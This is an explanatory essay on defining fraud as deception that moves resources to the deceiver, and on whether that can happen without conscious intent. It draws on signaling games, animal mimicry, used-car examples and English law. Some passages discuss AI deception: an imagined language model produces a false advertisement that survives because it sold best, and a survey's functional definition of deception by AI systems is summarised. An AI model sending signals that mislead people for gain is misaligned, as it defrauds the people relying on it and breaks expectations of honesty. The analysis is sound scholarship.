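# Fraud defined as deception that moves resources to the deceiver, and whether it applies to agents without conscious intent

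## What is the proposal to define fraud without intent?

Fraud is deception that gains the deceiver money, property or some other advantage. The usual definitions also require the deceiver to intend it. BIICL's *Relevant Definitions and Essential Elements*, a reference text from the British Institute of International and Comparative Law, describes fraud as an "intentional perversion of truth to induce another to part with something of value". Zack M. Davis (2020) proposed a definition without intent in half a sentence of *Algorithmic Intent*, an essay on the internet forum LessWrong. It counts as fraud any deception that moves resources to whoever sends the deceptive signal, so an insect, a company or a computer program could commit it. Davis spends most of the essay arguing that intent itself does not require a conscious mind.

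### The parts of an ordinary fraud

*Brothers Sentenced to Federal Prison in Connection With Used Car Odometer Scheme* (U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Maryland, 2025) describes a plain case of fraud. Between 2016 and 2019, two brothers in Maryland bought high-mileage cars at auction, altered the odometers to show an average of 124,000 fewer miles, obtained titles with the same false figures, and sold the cars. Both pleaded guilty. The judge sentenced one to 36 months in prison and the other to 18, and ordered them to pay their victims about $1.2 million.

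Alexi's *What are the elements of a fraud?* excerpts a 2020 ruling in which a California appeal court listed the elements of fraud: misrepresentation, knowledge of falsity, intent to induce reliance, justifiable reliance, and damages. The odometer scheme fits the list closely. The mileage on the dashboard and on the title was false, and the brothers knew this because they had made the changes themselves. Lawyers call such guilty knowledge scienter. The buyers relied on the figures when they agreed a price, and they lost money because they paid more than they probably would have if they had known the true mileage. The court's list does not include the deceiver's gain as a separate element, though gain was the purpose of this scheme.

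A dealer who sells a car without knowing that its odometer is faulty also gives a false figure to a buyer who relies on it and pays too much. Most people would call that a mistake. Davis meant a different kind of case, in which nobody knows of the falsehood, but it is not an accident because some process keeps producing it as long as it brings in resources.

### From sorting to algorithmic fraud

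*Partial summary of debate with Benquo and Jessicata [pt 1]* describes a long dispute on LessWrong, in which Davis had taken part, over what people may reasonably call lying. His essay approaches the question through a puzzle about consciousness. Philosophers sometimes imagine "zombies", beings physically identical to people but without any experience. Davis answers that when people talk about their experiences, something physical causes the talk, and whatever consciousness turns out to be, it must be among the causes. He then applies the same reasoning to intent. When a system keeps choosing actions that bring about a recognisable set of preferred results, he argues, something in the system must account for it, because it would not happen by coincidence. He calls that something "intent".

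His first illustration is sorting. A woman who alphabetises her bookshelf sees the covers and looks forward to finding things more easily, while a sorting program compares stored numbers without anticipating anything. Both take in a list and return the same items in order, and the theorems about sorting apply to both. For example, any method that can only compare two items at a time needs, on average, on the order of n log n comparisons to sort n items. Calling what the program does "artificial sorting" would add nothing.

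As Davis concedes, sorting does not require intent, so the comparison shows only that a word first used for people can come to apply to other things. He offers two tests for intent. Under the first, an observer may treat a system as pursuing a goal when that makes its effects easier to predict than simulating its inner workings would. The second, which he takes from the writer Alex Flint, is robustness. If somebody scrambles the shelf while the woman is out of the room, she will notice and sort it again. A typical sorting program cannot detect that somebody has reshuffled a part of the list it had already finished. On this test, the program does not intend a sorted list, even in Davis's broad sense of the word.

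People already apply such tests to one another when they look for hidden motives. Davis draws on Robin Hanson and Kevin Simler's discussion of why primates comb through each other's fur. A social purpose explains this grooming better than the obvious one, hygiene. Primates groom for longer than hygiene requires, they mostly groom others rather than themselves, and the time a species spends grooming correlates with the size of its social groups, not with the amount of fur. Grooming takes time and effort, which makes it a credible sign of trust.

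The human examples are closer to fraud. A father wants a calm talk with his teenage son, but "loses control" and makes threats. Davis contrasts this with a slip in arithmetic. Someone who forgets to carry the one and gets 161 for 143 + 28 gains nothing by the error and drops it once it is pointed out. The father tends to lose control when calm talk is not getting him what he wants. An error that serves its maker and resists correction looks like strategy, whatever the person feels. *On Intentionality*, another LessWrong essay, adds that people sometimes discover their own motives by reflecting on them, which suggests that the motives existed before anyone was aware of them.

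Evidence of this kind is indirect and can be weak. Davis describes mishearing a question about a cake recipe just when an honest answer would have embarrassed him, but he allows that his hearing may be slow. A single convenient error proves very little, so the inference needs a pattern of such errors, preferably one that persists when circumstances change.

What remains is a matter of vocabulary. Davis borrows an observation from Jessica Taylor, another writer in the same circle: "ice is a form of water" uses the word "water" more widely than "water is a liquid" does, and both uses are harmless so long as speakers make clear which they mean. "Algorithmic" is his marker for the wider use. Algorithmic intent is the goal towards which some process has optimised a system's behaviour, whether or not the system is aware of it. The other definitions need two more terms, a sender, which emits a signal,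 and a receiver, which changes its beliefs or actions because of it. They run as follows:

- Algorithmic honesty consists of signals that some process selects because they make receivers' beliefs more accurate.
- Algorithmic deception consists of signals that some process selects because they make receivers' beliefs less accurate.
- Algorithmic fraud is "deception that moves resources to the agent sending the deceptive signal".

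Davis rejects softening prefixes such as "quasi-". He calls a predatory *Photuris* firefly deceptive, without qualification, when it flashes another species' mating signal to lure prey. He expects people to use talk of unconscious motives to smear their rivals, but sets this worry aside because he holds that the only purpose of a description is to give a shorter account of what one observes. The commenter gjm replied beneath Davis's essay that Davis had not shown his usage to be shorter, since most talk of intent concerns human beings. A few months earlier, Benjamin Ross Hoffman (2020) had complained in *Can crimes be discussed literally?* that people use "fraud" both to describe conduct and to attack others, which makes plain description difficult.

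An earlier post by Davis, *Algorithms of Deception!*, helps to show why the condition about selection matters. He imagines a program called Reporter that observes a series of random numbers, in which 4 comes up one time in sixteen. Reporter passes on every 4 but only about a fifth of the other numbers. All of its reports are true, but a listener who takes them at face value concludes that 4 comes up about one time in four. Davis then turns Reporter into a person who, "entirely coincidentally", sells a good that the listener buys in proportion to how often she expects a 4. She therefore buys about four times as much as she needs, and when her plans collapse, he sincerely protests that he never told her anything untrue.

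In the story, the sender misleads the receiver and profits. This is algorithmic fraud if Reporter's habit of leaving out the other numbers persists because it sells goods. If the coincidence is real, the case is like the faulty odometer. Davis's later post *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!* replaces "intentionally" in traditional definitions of deception with "benefiting the sender", because behaviour that brings rewards tends to recur. Biologists and philosophers have worked out that idea in much more detail.

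### The advertisement that nobody meant to be false

Davis tests the definition on an imaginary lawsuit. A company advertises a product that it says will disinfect wolf bites. The product instead gives a customer cancer, and the customer sues for fraud. The company's lawyer, an AI, replies that the company used a language model (GPT-5, which did not exist when Davis wrote) to generate versions of the advertisement and kept the one that increased sales the most, so no human consciously intended to deceive anyone. Davis hopes this argument would not persuade a court.

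Such an advertisement could come about when a model writes many versions, some of which promise more than the product can deliver, and the company compares their sales. A promise to disinfect wolf bites attracts buyers whom a modest description would not, so the version with that promise wins. The comparison doesn't test whether the promise is true. Like the odometer scheme, the case has a false statement, a customer who relied on it, a loss and a gain, but it lacks the guilty knowledge. The company could repeat the procedure for every product it sells without any employee gaining that knowledge.

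Davis's wording does not quite fit his own example, however. He defines deception by selection for less accurate beliefs, but the filter in his example selects for sales. A truthful advertisement would have passed through it just as easily if it had sold as well. The example fits the definition only if the winning advertisement sold better because customers believed something untrue. That would more exactly be called functional deception, which is misleading a receiver with a signal that exists or persists because misleading benefits the sender, whether or not anyone intends it. Low accuracy and high sales would not be enough to show that a given advertisement meets that description.

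The example also doesn't establish anything about the law. It appeals to the reader's sense of justice, and it may be persuasive partly because of the people behind the filter. Someone at the company decided to select on sales without checking for truth, and a reader may blame that person for carelessness while still doubting that the filter, or the company as a whole, deceived anyone.

### Consciousness, intent and function

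Disputes over such cases often confuse consciousness, intent and function. Consciousness is experience, meaning that being in a certain state feels like something. Intent is acting for a goal. The function of a behaviour is the effect for which a process such as evolution, training or a sales filter selected it.

A behaviour can have a function without any intent behind it. A reader called Viliam objected that Davis uses "intent" so broadly that a man with white skin "intends" to get more vitamin D from the sun, even if he has never heard of vitamin D. Another reader, Said Achmiz, answered with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which means explaining a thing's behaviour by treating it as an agent with goals. The stance is worth taking where it makes the behaviour much simpler to describe. It does not do so for skin colour, so skin colour involves no algorithmic intent.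 This reply defends the word "intent", but it also shows that Davis's definition of deception does not rely on that word, because selection is enough to meet the definition. Natural selection shaped the firefly's flash over many generations, and the firefly needs no goal other than to eat.

Philosophers have defined deception by function in humans too. According to *A Functional Analysis of Self-Deception*, a person deceives herself when her behaviour has the function of misleading and contributes to her being misled, whether or not she planned it.

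The strongest objection concerns intent in machines. *Machine Intentions* sets out an argument by the philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker: an agent must be able to form intentions, forming intentions requires an irreducible first-person perspective, machines lack one, and so machines are not agents. If Baker is right, no machine can commit fraud in the ordinary sense. Her argument does not rule out algorithmic fraud, though, because a signal can have the function of misleading even if nothing in the system that sends it has a first-person perspective. She and Davis would still disagree about whether the word "intent" applies to machines.

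Lawyers may be able to avoid that dispute. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) accept that AI systems "lack minds in any conventional sense". They argue that courts routinely infer, impute or even invent intent to allocate blame and manage risk, and that the law has never used intent simply to describe inner states.

Four kinds of candidate could commit fraud without a conscious intent to deceive:

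- People with unconscious motives, such as a salesman who sincerely believes whatever helps him sell. He is conscious, but not of the motive that matters.
- Evolved organisms, such as the *Photuris* firefly, whose signals natural selection has shaped.
- Organisations, whose procedures may keep the claims that sell even though every employee is honest. The employees have experiences; it is much less clear that the company has any of its own.
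- AI systems, which may send misleading messages because training or later filtering rewarded the results.

Nobody has settled whether present AI systems are conscious. If they are not, they would be non-conscious agents, meaning systems that select actions towards a goal without any experience of doing so. This matters for fraud because, if guilty knowledge requires experience, such a system could never have it, no matter how many people it misled or how much money it gained by deceiving them.

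## When is a signal deceptive if nobody means to deceive?

Most work on deception without intent uses sender-receiver games, simple models of communication that the philosopher David Lewis introduced in 1969. In his 2010 book *Signals*, Brian Skyrms extended them to cases where the sender and receiver have different interests, which makes deception possible. Neither needs a mind, and Skyrms wanted the models to cover even the signals that bacteria send and receive.

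### How signals acquire meaning

In each round of a signaling game, the state of the world is set at random. The sender observes the state and sends a signal. The receiver observes only the signal and chooses an act, and the state and the act together determine what each of them gains. *Propositional content in signals* (Skyrms and Barrett, 2019) gives the example of a husband who phones his wife to ask whether it is raining where they plan to meet. If she says it is, he brings an umbrella, and both are better off if he has one only when it is raining.

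The wife's words already have a meaning, but the players can also start with signals that have none. Skyrms pictures each state as an urn of coloured balls, with one colour for each signal. When a state occurs, the sender draws a ball from that state's urn and sends the matching signal. If the receiver then does something that benefits the sender, more balls of that colour go into the urn. The receiver's habits adjust in a similar way. After many rounds, one signal usually goes with rain and another with sunshine.

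A signal carries information about a state if it changes the probability of that state. Skyrms measures the change by dividing the new probability by the old one and taking the base-2 logarithm, so a signal that doubles a probability carries one bit in favour of that state. The new probability depends on how often the sender uses the signal in each state. If the sender gained from every mistake the receiver made, any regular link between signals and states would help the receiver, so the sender would do better to break the link, and the signals would then carry no information.

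This makes lying hard to describe. *Maybe Lying Can’t Exist?!* gives the example of someone who says "dog" while pointing at a dog four times out of five and at a tree the fifth time. A child who learns only from these frequencies will conclude that "dog" means a dog with probability 0.8 and a tree with probability 0.2, and on that reading the speaker has never said anything false.

### Benefit in place of intent

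On the traditional view, to deceive someone is to intentionally cause her to have a false belief. In *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, Don Fallis and Peter Lewis find this view too narrow even for people. A big bet in poker may not convince an opponent that the player holds a strong hand, but it can create enough doubt to make him fold. Fireflies and butterflies also mislead other animals without intending to. The functional definition therefore requires neither intent nor a false belief. A signal deceives if it makes the receiver's beliefs less accurate and this benefits the sender. For a simple organism, "beliefs" means only the probabilities of the possible states of the world given the signal.

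The benefit condition rules out accidents, as intent did in the traditional view. It can do so because, as Davis noted, behaviour that benefits an agent tends to recur. Skyrms and Barrett describe experiments in which researchers put pieces of banana on platforms near a group of capuchin monkeys. Subordinate monkeys gave false predator alarms, nearly always when a more dominant monkey had the food. About 40% of these calls made nearby dominant monkeys flee, and when a call worked, the caller got more to eat about 70% of the time. A monkey that mistakes a shadow for a predator also gives a false alarm, but any benefit it gets is not why monkeys keep making such mistakes.

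For a misleading signal to count as deceptive, it has to benefit the sender in a way that keeps the signal in use. Skyrms compares the sender's payoff with what she would have received if the receiver had known the truth. Fallis and Lewis construct a game in which a misleading signal passes this test, because it earns the sender 4 when the truth would have earned her 0. But she also has an uninformative signal that would earn her 12, and her signals in that state earn 4.5 on average. Since the misleading signal earns less than this average, selection would make it rarer, and its appearance in any given round could be an accident.

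Skyrms also requires that the deception leave the receiver worse off, though he doubts that this requirement matters much. Fallis and Lewis drop it. People tell white lies for the listener's own good, and the receiver's loss doesn't explain why a signal recurs. Fraud is narrower than deception because it requires that resources reach the deceiver.

### The firefly that stops deceiving

The predatory firefly that Davis calls deceptive is a hard case for this definition. In his simplified version, a male approaches a new area of forest that may contain a mate, a predator or neither. The table shows the probabilities the male acts on at three points.

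| | Mate | Predator | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any flash | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| After a flash, when only mates flash | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| After a flash, once males have adapted to mimics | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

At first only mates flash, so a flash rules out a predator. Then a mutant predator copies the signal. A male that sees the copy treats a predator as impossible when one is waiting for him, which is as inaccurate as a belief can be. The predator eats him and leaves more offspring that flash in the same way, so both conditions of the definition hold.

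Over many generations the males adapt. If every mate and every predator now flashes, a male will see a flash in 1/3 + 1/6 = 1/2 of all areas. The probability of a mate, given a flash, is 1/3 divided by 1/2, or 2/3, and the probability of a predator is 1/6 divided by 1/2, or 1/3. So when the flash comes from a predator, the male's belief in the true state doubles from 1/6 to 1/3, a gain of one bit. By the definition, the mimic has informed the male and no longer deceives him, even though it still eats him if he comes down.

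Fallis and Lewis accept this result. They compare the flash to a shell game in which a ball lies under one of three cups. Someone who lifts the third cup and finds it empty raises her belief in each of the other two from 1/3 to 1/2. One of those two beliefs is false, so Skyrms's original test, under which any rise in the probability of a false state is misleading, would imply that the empty cup misled her. Fallis and Lewis reject that test because she has plainly learned something. The flash also informs the male, since it rules out "nothing here" and leaves mates twice as likely as predators, as before. Fallis and Lewis call the predator sneaky but not deceptive. In *Animal deception and the content of signals* (2021), however, they propose a new account of what signals mean, on which mimicry does mislead the receiver.

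Accepting the result would have odd consequences for fraud. Once buyers know that some sellers wind back odometers, a low reading means "low mileage or a doctored odometer". When the odometer is doctored, that message is true, and the reading makes the buyer more confident of it. The more common the trick became, the less it would count as deception, although buyers would still overpay for the doctored cars.

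### Which beliefs have to become less accurate

Part of the trouble is that the measure of accuracy depends only on the probability of the true state. A commenter beneath *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!* showed this with an example. Someone is looking for an object that is equally likely to lie north, east, south or west, and she meets a witness who knows where it is. She knows that two thirds of witnesses want to help her and one third want to hinder her by naming the opposite direction.

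Suppose the object lies to the north and a hostile witness says "south". The seeker could hear "south" from a helpful witness if the object were in the south, with probability 1/4 × 2/3 = 1/6, or from a hostile witness if it were in the north, with probability 1/4 × 1/3 = 1/12. She therefore assigns 2/3 to south and 1/3 to north. The probability she gives to the true location has risen from 1/4 to 1/3, so by Davis's measure the witness has informed her, even though she then walks directly away from the object.

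Another commenter's example suggests that the measure also depends on how one divides up the possibilities. Suppose that of every hundred people, 49 are good and truthful, 49 are evil and truthful, and 2 are evil liars. A stranger from the last group says he is good. The listener's belief that he is an evil liar rises from 2% to about 4%, which makes it more accurate. But if she is deciding whether to befriend him, what matters is her belief that he is evil, and that becomes much less accurate, falling from 51% to about 4%.

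Measuring accuracy differently solves some of this. Philosophers have not agreed on the right measure, but a common candidate, the Brier rule, adds up the squared errors across all the states. In the direction case, the total error rises from 0.75 to about 0.89, so the hostile witness does mislead the seeker. In the firefly case, it falls from about 1.06 to 0.89, so the mimic still counts as informative. The results differ because the witness makes a false direction more likely relative to the true one, while the flash leaves the ratio of mates to predators unchanged.

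The commenter who raised the direction case proposed looking at what the receiver expects to gain by acting. If the male firefly gains *v* from reaching a mate and loses *c* from reaching a predator, his expected gain from approaching is *v*/3 − *c*/6 before the flash and 2*v*/3 − *c*/3 after it, exactly twice as much. So if approaching was already worthwhile, the flash makes it look even better when a predator is there and approaching is fatal. This explains why the predator flashes, but it also means that identifying a deception requires knowing what the receiver wants.

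Skyrms and Barrett distinguish what a signal means from the information it carries, without changing the probabilities. They first sort uses of the signal by whether sender and receiver have a common interest. A *Photinus* female and a *Photinus* male both gain if he finds her. In those encounters the flash comes from a receptive female, and this fixes its meaning in all encounters, so the signal is false when a predator sends it, however well the males have adapted. In the same way, "wolf" does not get its meaning from boys who cry wolf for fun, and "Louis Vuitton" does not get its meaning from people who sell plastic copies, even if those sellers account for most uses of the name.

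This proposal fits false advertising well. "Disinfects" gets its meaning from nurses and patients who both want a clean wound, so the claim about wolf bites is false no matter how many sellers exaggerate. But as Skyrms and Barrett acknowledge, the proposal does not cover a signal that sender and receiver never use with a common interest. It also explains falsehood better than misleading truths. Davis's imaginary program Reporter sent only true reports, so we still have to look at its listener's probabilities to show that it misled her.

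### A fair bargain that counts as deception

Even with a better measure of accuracy, the definition may cover too much. The dispute is over a game devised by Skyrms, which Fallis and Lewis illustrate with an imaginary species. Females of the species come in three equally common types, and the male has to choose where to mate. Each cell gives the female's payoff first, then the male's.

| Female's type | Dry land | Water | Beach |
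|---|---|---|---|
| Terrestrial | 2, 10 | 0, 0 | 10, 8 |
| Amphibious | 0, 0 | 2, 10 | 10, 8 |
| Purely aquatic | 0, 0 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |

The male would like to know which type of female he has met. Terrestrial and amphibious females both prefer the beach, so they gain if he cannot tell them apart, because he will then choose the beach, where he is certain to get 8, over land or water, where he would get 5 on average.

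Fallis and Lewis find clear deception in one version of the game. Terrestrial females signal "terrestrial" seven times out of nine and "amphibious" otherwise, and amphibious females do the reverse. When an amphibious female signals "terrestrial", the probability the male assigns to her being amphibious drops from 1/3 to 2/9. He takes her to the beach, and she gets her maximum payoff of 10. The arrangement is stable because neither side can do better by changing its behaviour alone.

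The example also counts against two rival theories. Peter Godfrey-Smith defines deception as using a signal in a way that would undermine the whole signalling system if it became more common. But even if every amphibious female signalled "terrestrial" every time, the male would still do best on the beach. Gregory McWhirter holds that a deceiver uses a signal differently from the rest of the population, but in this game all the females can follow the same strategy.

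*Deception as Cooperation* (Martínez, 2019) accepts that misleadingness plus benefit captures an important part of deception, but denies that it amounts to manipulation. In Martínez's view, the two players are jointly building a channel that turns states into acts, and one should judge the channel as a whole. The best channel for the females gives them an average payoff of 10 and the males about 8.7. The best channel for the males gives them 10 and the females about 4.7. A fair designer might choose a channel halfway between these, which gives the females about 7.3 and the males about 9.3.

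In one set of signals that achieves this, terrestrial females signal "beach" 70% of the time and "dry land" otherwise. Amphibious females signal "beach" 30% of the time and "water" otherwise, and purely aquatic females always signal "water". The male goes where the signal directs him. After "beach", he puts the chance that the female is terrestrial at 70% and the chance that she is amphibious at 30%. So when an amphibious female signals "beach", his belief that she is amphibious falls from about 33% to 30%, and she gets a payoff of 10 instead of the 2 she would have got from an honest signal. This counts as deception under Skyrms's test and under the accuracy measures that Fallis and Lewis favour, even though the arrangement is as fair as possible to both sides.

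Martínez concedes that his compromise is unstable. An amphibious female would gain by signalling "beach" every time, so something outside the game would have to enforce the bargain. That makes it a poor model of evolved signals, though people can enforce such bargains with contracts. Judging only the whole channel also overlooks harm to individuals. Male fireflies that answer flashes presumably do better on average than those that ignore them, or the habit would have died out, but the males that meet predators still die. Martínez does establish that functional deception need not be exploitative, so anyone who wants to condemn it has to give a further reason.

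In his reply, *Comment on “Deception as Cooperation”*, Davis accepts most of the argument. His example is a health agency that advises the public against buying face masks during a shortage so that doctors will have enough. The advice looks dishonest as a report on how to avoid disease, but it may work well as a way of steering behaviour. Davis still distinguishes between signals that some process has optimised to reflect the world and signals it has optimised to control what others do. That distinction depends on what a signal is for, which the probabilities and payoffs of a single game do not determine.

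### Deception as a function

Some philosophers therefore define deception by function. Artiga and Paternotte (2023), in *Deception as Mimicry*, hold that a trait deceives if its function is to put the receiver, by partly copying a model, into the same representational state the model would produce, but with false content. The function of a stick insect's shape, for example, is to make a bird register a branch. The definition doesn't require a signal. It also covers orchids of the genus *Ophrys*, which resemble female bees, so that male bees try to mate with them and carry off pollen. It excludes some tricks, such as colouring that breaks up an animal's outline, which may save the animal from a predator but copies nothing.

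On this account the adapted firefly still deceives, because its flash has the function of making the male register a *Photinus* female where there is none. An altered odometer likewise copies the odometer of a car that has done fewer miles. The drawback is that applying the account requires knowing what a bee's or a firefly's inner states represent, and Artiga and Paternotte deliberately use a broad notion of representation.

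Krstić (2023), in *A Functional Analysis of Human Deception*, extends the approach to people. He too holds that a behaviour gets its function from past selection. A hog-nosed snake plays dead, which misleads predators and so drives them away. That benefit explains why the snake has a behaviour whose function is to mislead. Krstić thinks people are often in the snake's position, knowing that a behaviour gets results but not that it does so by misleading others.

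Krstić's best example comes from Renaissance Italy, where women used belladonna extract to enlarge their pupils because they thought large pupils were beautiful. According to research he cites, pupils also widen during sexual arousal, and men may find large pupils attractive for that reason. If so, the extract worked by giving a false impression of arousal, which the women could not have intended because they did not know of the link. Krstić calls such behaviour deceptive and reserves "deceitful" for people who intend to mislead. A father who tells his son in good faith that the son's keys are on the desk, when they are not, also misleads him, but Krstić does not call this deceptive because sincere reports do not have the function of misleading.

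The belladonna case depends on a hypothesis about why men like large pupils, and it would fail as an example of deception if men simply found them pretty. Krstić's other examples include a television presenter whose make-up makes him look younger. Many readers will hesitate to call that deception. Krstić replies that people feel tricked when they discover how much make-up someone wears. That is some evidence for his view, but the example also shows how much harmless conduct the definition covers.

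If deception is defined by its history, the first mutant firefly's flash was not deceptive. With no history, it had no function yet, so it misled its victim by accident. Later flashes are deceptive because earlier ones succeeded. The accuracy definition nearly reverses this, counting the early flashes as deceptive and the later ones, after the males have adapted, as informative. For fraud, the historical definition implies that a misleading sales pitch arising by chance becomes deceptive only once its success has kept it in use.

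### What the sender has to know about its audience

The economist Sobel (2019), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, separates lying from deception. A lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false, given the accepted meaning of the words. Whether it deceives depends on how the audience interprets it. If sellers exaggerate the quality of their goods and buyers discount the claims by exactly the right amount, the sellers lie but deceive nobody.

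For Sobel, a message deceives if another message available to the sender would have left the receiver with beliefs closer to the truth. More exactly, the beliefs after the deceptive message must be a mixture of the beliefs the better message would have produced and beliefs that rule out the truth. In the direction case, "south" leaves the seeker with 1/3 for north and 2/3 for south, while "north" would have left her with 2/3 for north and 1/3 for south. Her actual beliefs are an equal mixture of those "north" would have produced and a false certainty about south, so the hostile witness deceives her. The rise in her belief in north from 1/4 to 1/3 no longer matters, because Sobel does not compare her beliefs with those she started from.

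Whether he counts the adapted firefly as deceptive depends on what other signals it can send. If the predator can only flash or stay dark, and males take darkness to mean that nobody is there, it does not deceive by flashing, because staying dark would be no more accurate. If it also had a flash that males recognised as a predator's, copying a mate's flash would be deceptive.

Sobel says that deception requires a "theory of mind", meaning that the sender has a model of how the audience will interpret its behaviour. Fireflies probably don't meet that requirement. But his formula refers only to the beliefs that each message would produce in the receiver, and an observer could work those out even for a sender that has no such model. Like intent, benefit and function in the other accounts, the requirement seems to rule out accidental cases, because a sender who knows how the audience will read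 a message does not mislead it by accident. Sobel leaves benefit out of his definition of deception and uses "bluff" for a deception meant to benefit the sender, so his bluffs are the closest match to functional deception.

AI researchers have also adopted a functional definition. *AI Deception*, a survey by Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues (2025), sets aside whether an AI system has intentions and gives three conditions for deception. The receiver's action must actually or potentially benefit the sender. The action must be a reasonable response to what the receiver believes. And the receiver's belief must differ from the sender's, though it need not be false. The survey uses this definition to distinguish deception from hallucination, in which a system produces false or unfounded content without gaining anything from the receiver's response.

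The third condition fits poorly with the aim of the definition because, although it avoids intentions, it requires the sender to have beliefs, which a firefly may lack and which are hard to establish in a language model. It would also miss a salesman who has come to believe his own pitch, since his customers end up believing what he does. Elsewhere Chen and colleagues use a looser test of whether the signals systematically induce false beliefs that change the receiver's actions in the sender's favour. This test can cover the sincere salesman, and it can be applied to a language model without first settling what the model believes.

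## What does it mean for deception to move resources to the deceiver?

On Davis's definition, a deceptive signal is fraud only if it also moves resources to the sender. By Skyrms's test of benefit, applied to resources, the deception benefits the sender if the sender ends up with more than it would have had if the receiver had believed the truth. For this to be a transfer, the extra resources must also have come from the receiver, who had them beforehand and gave them up because of the false belief.

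### Benefit without a transfer

Many animals benefit from deception without taking anything from the animal they deceive. A stick insect survives because a bird mistakes it for a twig, and a harmless hoverfly survives because it looks like a wasp. In both cases the bird misses a meal, but the insect takes nothing the bird already had. A hoax may benefit nobody, as when someone anonymously posts a faked photograph of a sea monster and misleads thousands of people but gains nothing.

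A deceptive signal alone doesn't show whether a transfer will follow. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (Xiao, Sellars and Scheffler, 2025) discusses experiments in which researchers send people fake phishing messages, measure the response, and then throw the results away. A criminal could send the same message and empty the victim's bank account.

The condition that the receiver had the resource beforehand excludes camouflage. Without it, the stick insect would pass the test, because a bird that knew the truth would have eaten it. But the condition can also exclude cases that most people would call fraud. For example, a borrower who falsely tells his lender that he has already repaid a loan only keeps money he was holding. Unlike the insect, he owes the receiver what he keeps. Among people, then, what the receiver "had" must include what others owe her.

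Predators that lure their prey do take a resource, which is the prey's own body. The predatory firefly does this, and *Aggressive Mimicry and the Evolution of the Human Cognitive Niche* describes herons that use bread, feathers or insects as bait for fish. The test is easier to apply when the resource can pass from one owner to another.

### The drongo's false alarms

The fork-tailed drongo, an African bird, steals food by giving false alarm calls. Drongos follow other animals, including meerkats and birds called pied babblers, and give alarm calls when they see a predator, so the other animals run for cover. But when one of these animals finds a large piece of food, a drongo may call although there is no predator, and then take the food the animal leaves behind. *Deception by Flexible Alarm Mimicry in an African Bird* (Flower, Gribble and Ridley, 2014) studied 64 wild drongos in the Kalahari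 Desert and recorded 688 attempted thefts in 847.5 hours of observation. Stolen food makes up 23% of what drongos eat, by mass.

A successful theft is a transfer because the babbler had the food first and would have kept eating if it had known there was no predator. One of the team's experiments supports the second point. The researchers gave food to 20 babblers and played each one four drongo calls: a territorial call, the drongo's own alarm, and its imitations of a starling's alarm and a babbler's alarm. The response to the territorial call gives a rough idea of how babblers behave when they think they are safe, and they stopped feeding for longer after any of the alarms. They also reacted for longer to the imitations than to the drongo's own alarm.

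Babblers learn to discount an alarm they hear too often. In a second experiment, 22 babblers each heard three alarms at 20-minute intervals. Their reaction weakened when all three were the same, but not when the third was different. Wild drongos behave as though they exploit this. In 151 repeated attempts on the same target, they changed their call about three times in four. They were more likely to change it after a failed theft, and changing it then made the next attempt more likely to succeed. The statistical evidence for these two patterns is modest (p-values of 0.039 and 0.045), but the patterns suggest that whether a call brings in food affects which call the drongo uses next. That would make the calls deceptive in the functional sense, whatever the drongo intends. Flower told National Geographic (2014) that simple mechanisms might explain the behaviour, and that animals can do something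 people do without thinking as people do.

Babblers still gain from having drongos around, because they spend less time looking out for predators and find more food when a drongo is keeping watch. *The evolution of eavesdropping on heterospecific alarm calls* describes the false alarms as something babblers must tolerate in return for better protection. Martínez, who judges a signalling arrangement as a whole, might therefore consider this a reasonable bargain. The transfer test applies to one signal at a time, so each theft by false alarm meets it. Similarly, a shopkeeper who usually gives the right change still takes money from a customer he short-changes.

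A false signal moves no resources if the receiver doesn't believe it. *Who do you trust?* (Cunha and Griesser, 2021) reports that Siberian jays sometimes intrude on their neighbours' territory and give false warnings to get at food, but that the resident breeding birds often ignore them. When the researchers played recorded warnings, the breeders fled sooner and stayed away longer if the caller was a former member of their group. Whether a false warning gets the caller food could therefore depend on who the caller is.

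### A lie about a car

Trade is more complicated than theft because the deceiver usually gives something in return. Suppose a buyer thinks a used car has a 0.6 probability of being good and worth 1,000 to her, and a 0.4 probability of being bad and worth 200. The seller knows it is bad and asks for 700. Without more information, the buyer values the car at 0.6 × 1,000 + 0.4 × 200 = 680, so she refuses. If the seller tells her the car is good and she believes him, she pays 700 for something worth 200 and loses 500. If the car is also worth 200 to the seller, he gains the 500 she loses.

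The test compares the lie with the truth, not with silence, and this choice can change the result. If the price were 600, the buyer would have bought the car without hearing anything about its condition, because 600 is less than 680. The lie would then move nothing compared with silence, but it would cost her 400 compared with the truth. The truth is the better comparison for a theory of deception, since a lie can stop a buyer from learning what she would otherwise have found out, for example from a mechanic. However, the losses measured this way include some that her own optimism would have caused anyway.

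Now suppose the price is 150. The buyer would buy the bad car at that price even if she knew the truth, because it is worth 200 to her. The lie makes her expect a much better bargain, and she will be disappointed, but the same car and the same money would have changed hands without the lie, so it hasn't moved any resources.

In another variant, the car is worth 700 to the buyer and the seller tells the truth about its condition. But he is a dealer, and she refuses to buy from dealers, so he pretends to be a private owner. She pays 700 that she would otherwise have kept and receives a car worth 700.

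| | If the buyer knew the truth | After the lie | Money the lie moves | Buyer's net loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad car at 700 | She refuses | She pays 700 for a car worth 200 | 700 | 500 |
| Bad car at 150 | She pays 150 for a car worth 200 | The same | 0 | 0 |
| Dealer posing as a private owner, at 700 | She refuses | She pays 700 for a car worth 700 | 700 | 0 |

Davis's phrase "moves resources" could refer to either of the last two columns. If it means a net loss, the dealer in the bottom row has not committed algorithmic fraud. This reading ties fraud closely to harm, but the size of the loss depends on how one values what the buyer received. If she would have paid a dealer only 600 for the same car, the lie cost her 100 by her own standards. If the phrase means any payment that the deception brings about, one only needs to know what she would have done had she known the truth. But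 then a salesman commits fraud if he closes a sale by pretending to support the customer's football team.

### How the law counts gain and loss

In England, Wales and Northern Ireland, section 5 of the *Fraud Act 2006* limits gain and loss to money and other property, including intangible property. Gain includes keeping what one has, and loss includes not getting what one might get, so the definitions cover a borrower who lies about having repaid a loan. The Act makes obtaining services dishonestly a separate offence.

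The Act is wider than Davis's definition. It covers deceivers who intend the gain for someone else or intend only to cause a loss, so a hoax that benefits nobody can be fraud if its author means it to cost the victim money. The gain or loss also doesn't have to happen. *The industrialisation of fraud* (Collins, 2026) describes the offence as one of process rather than outcome, since the victim need not lose anything or even believe the lie. A human seller whose false claims were disbelieved, as the jays' warnings were, could still be guilty.

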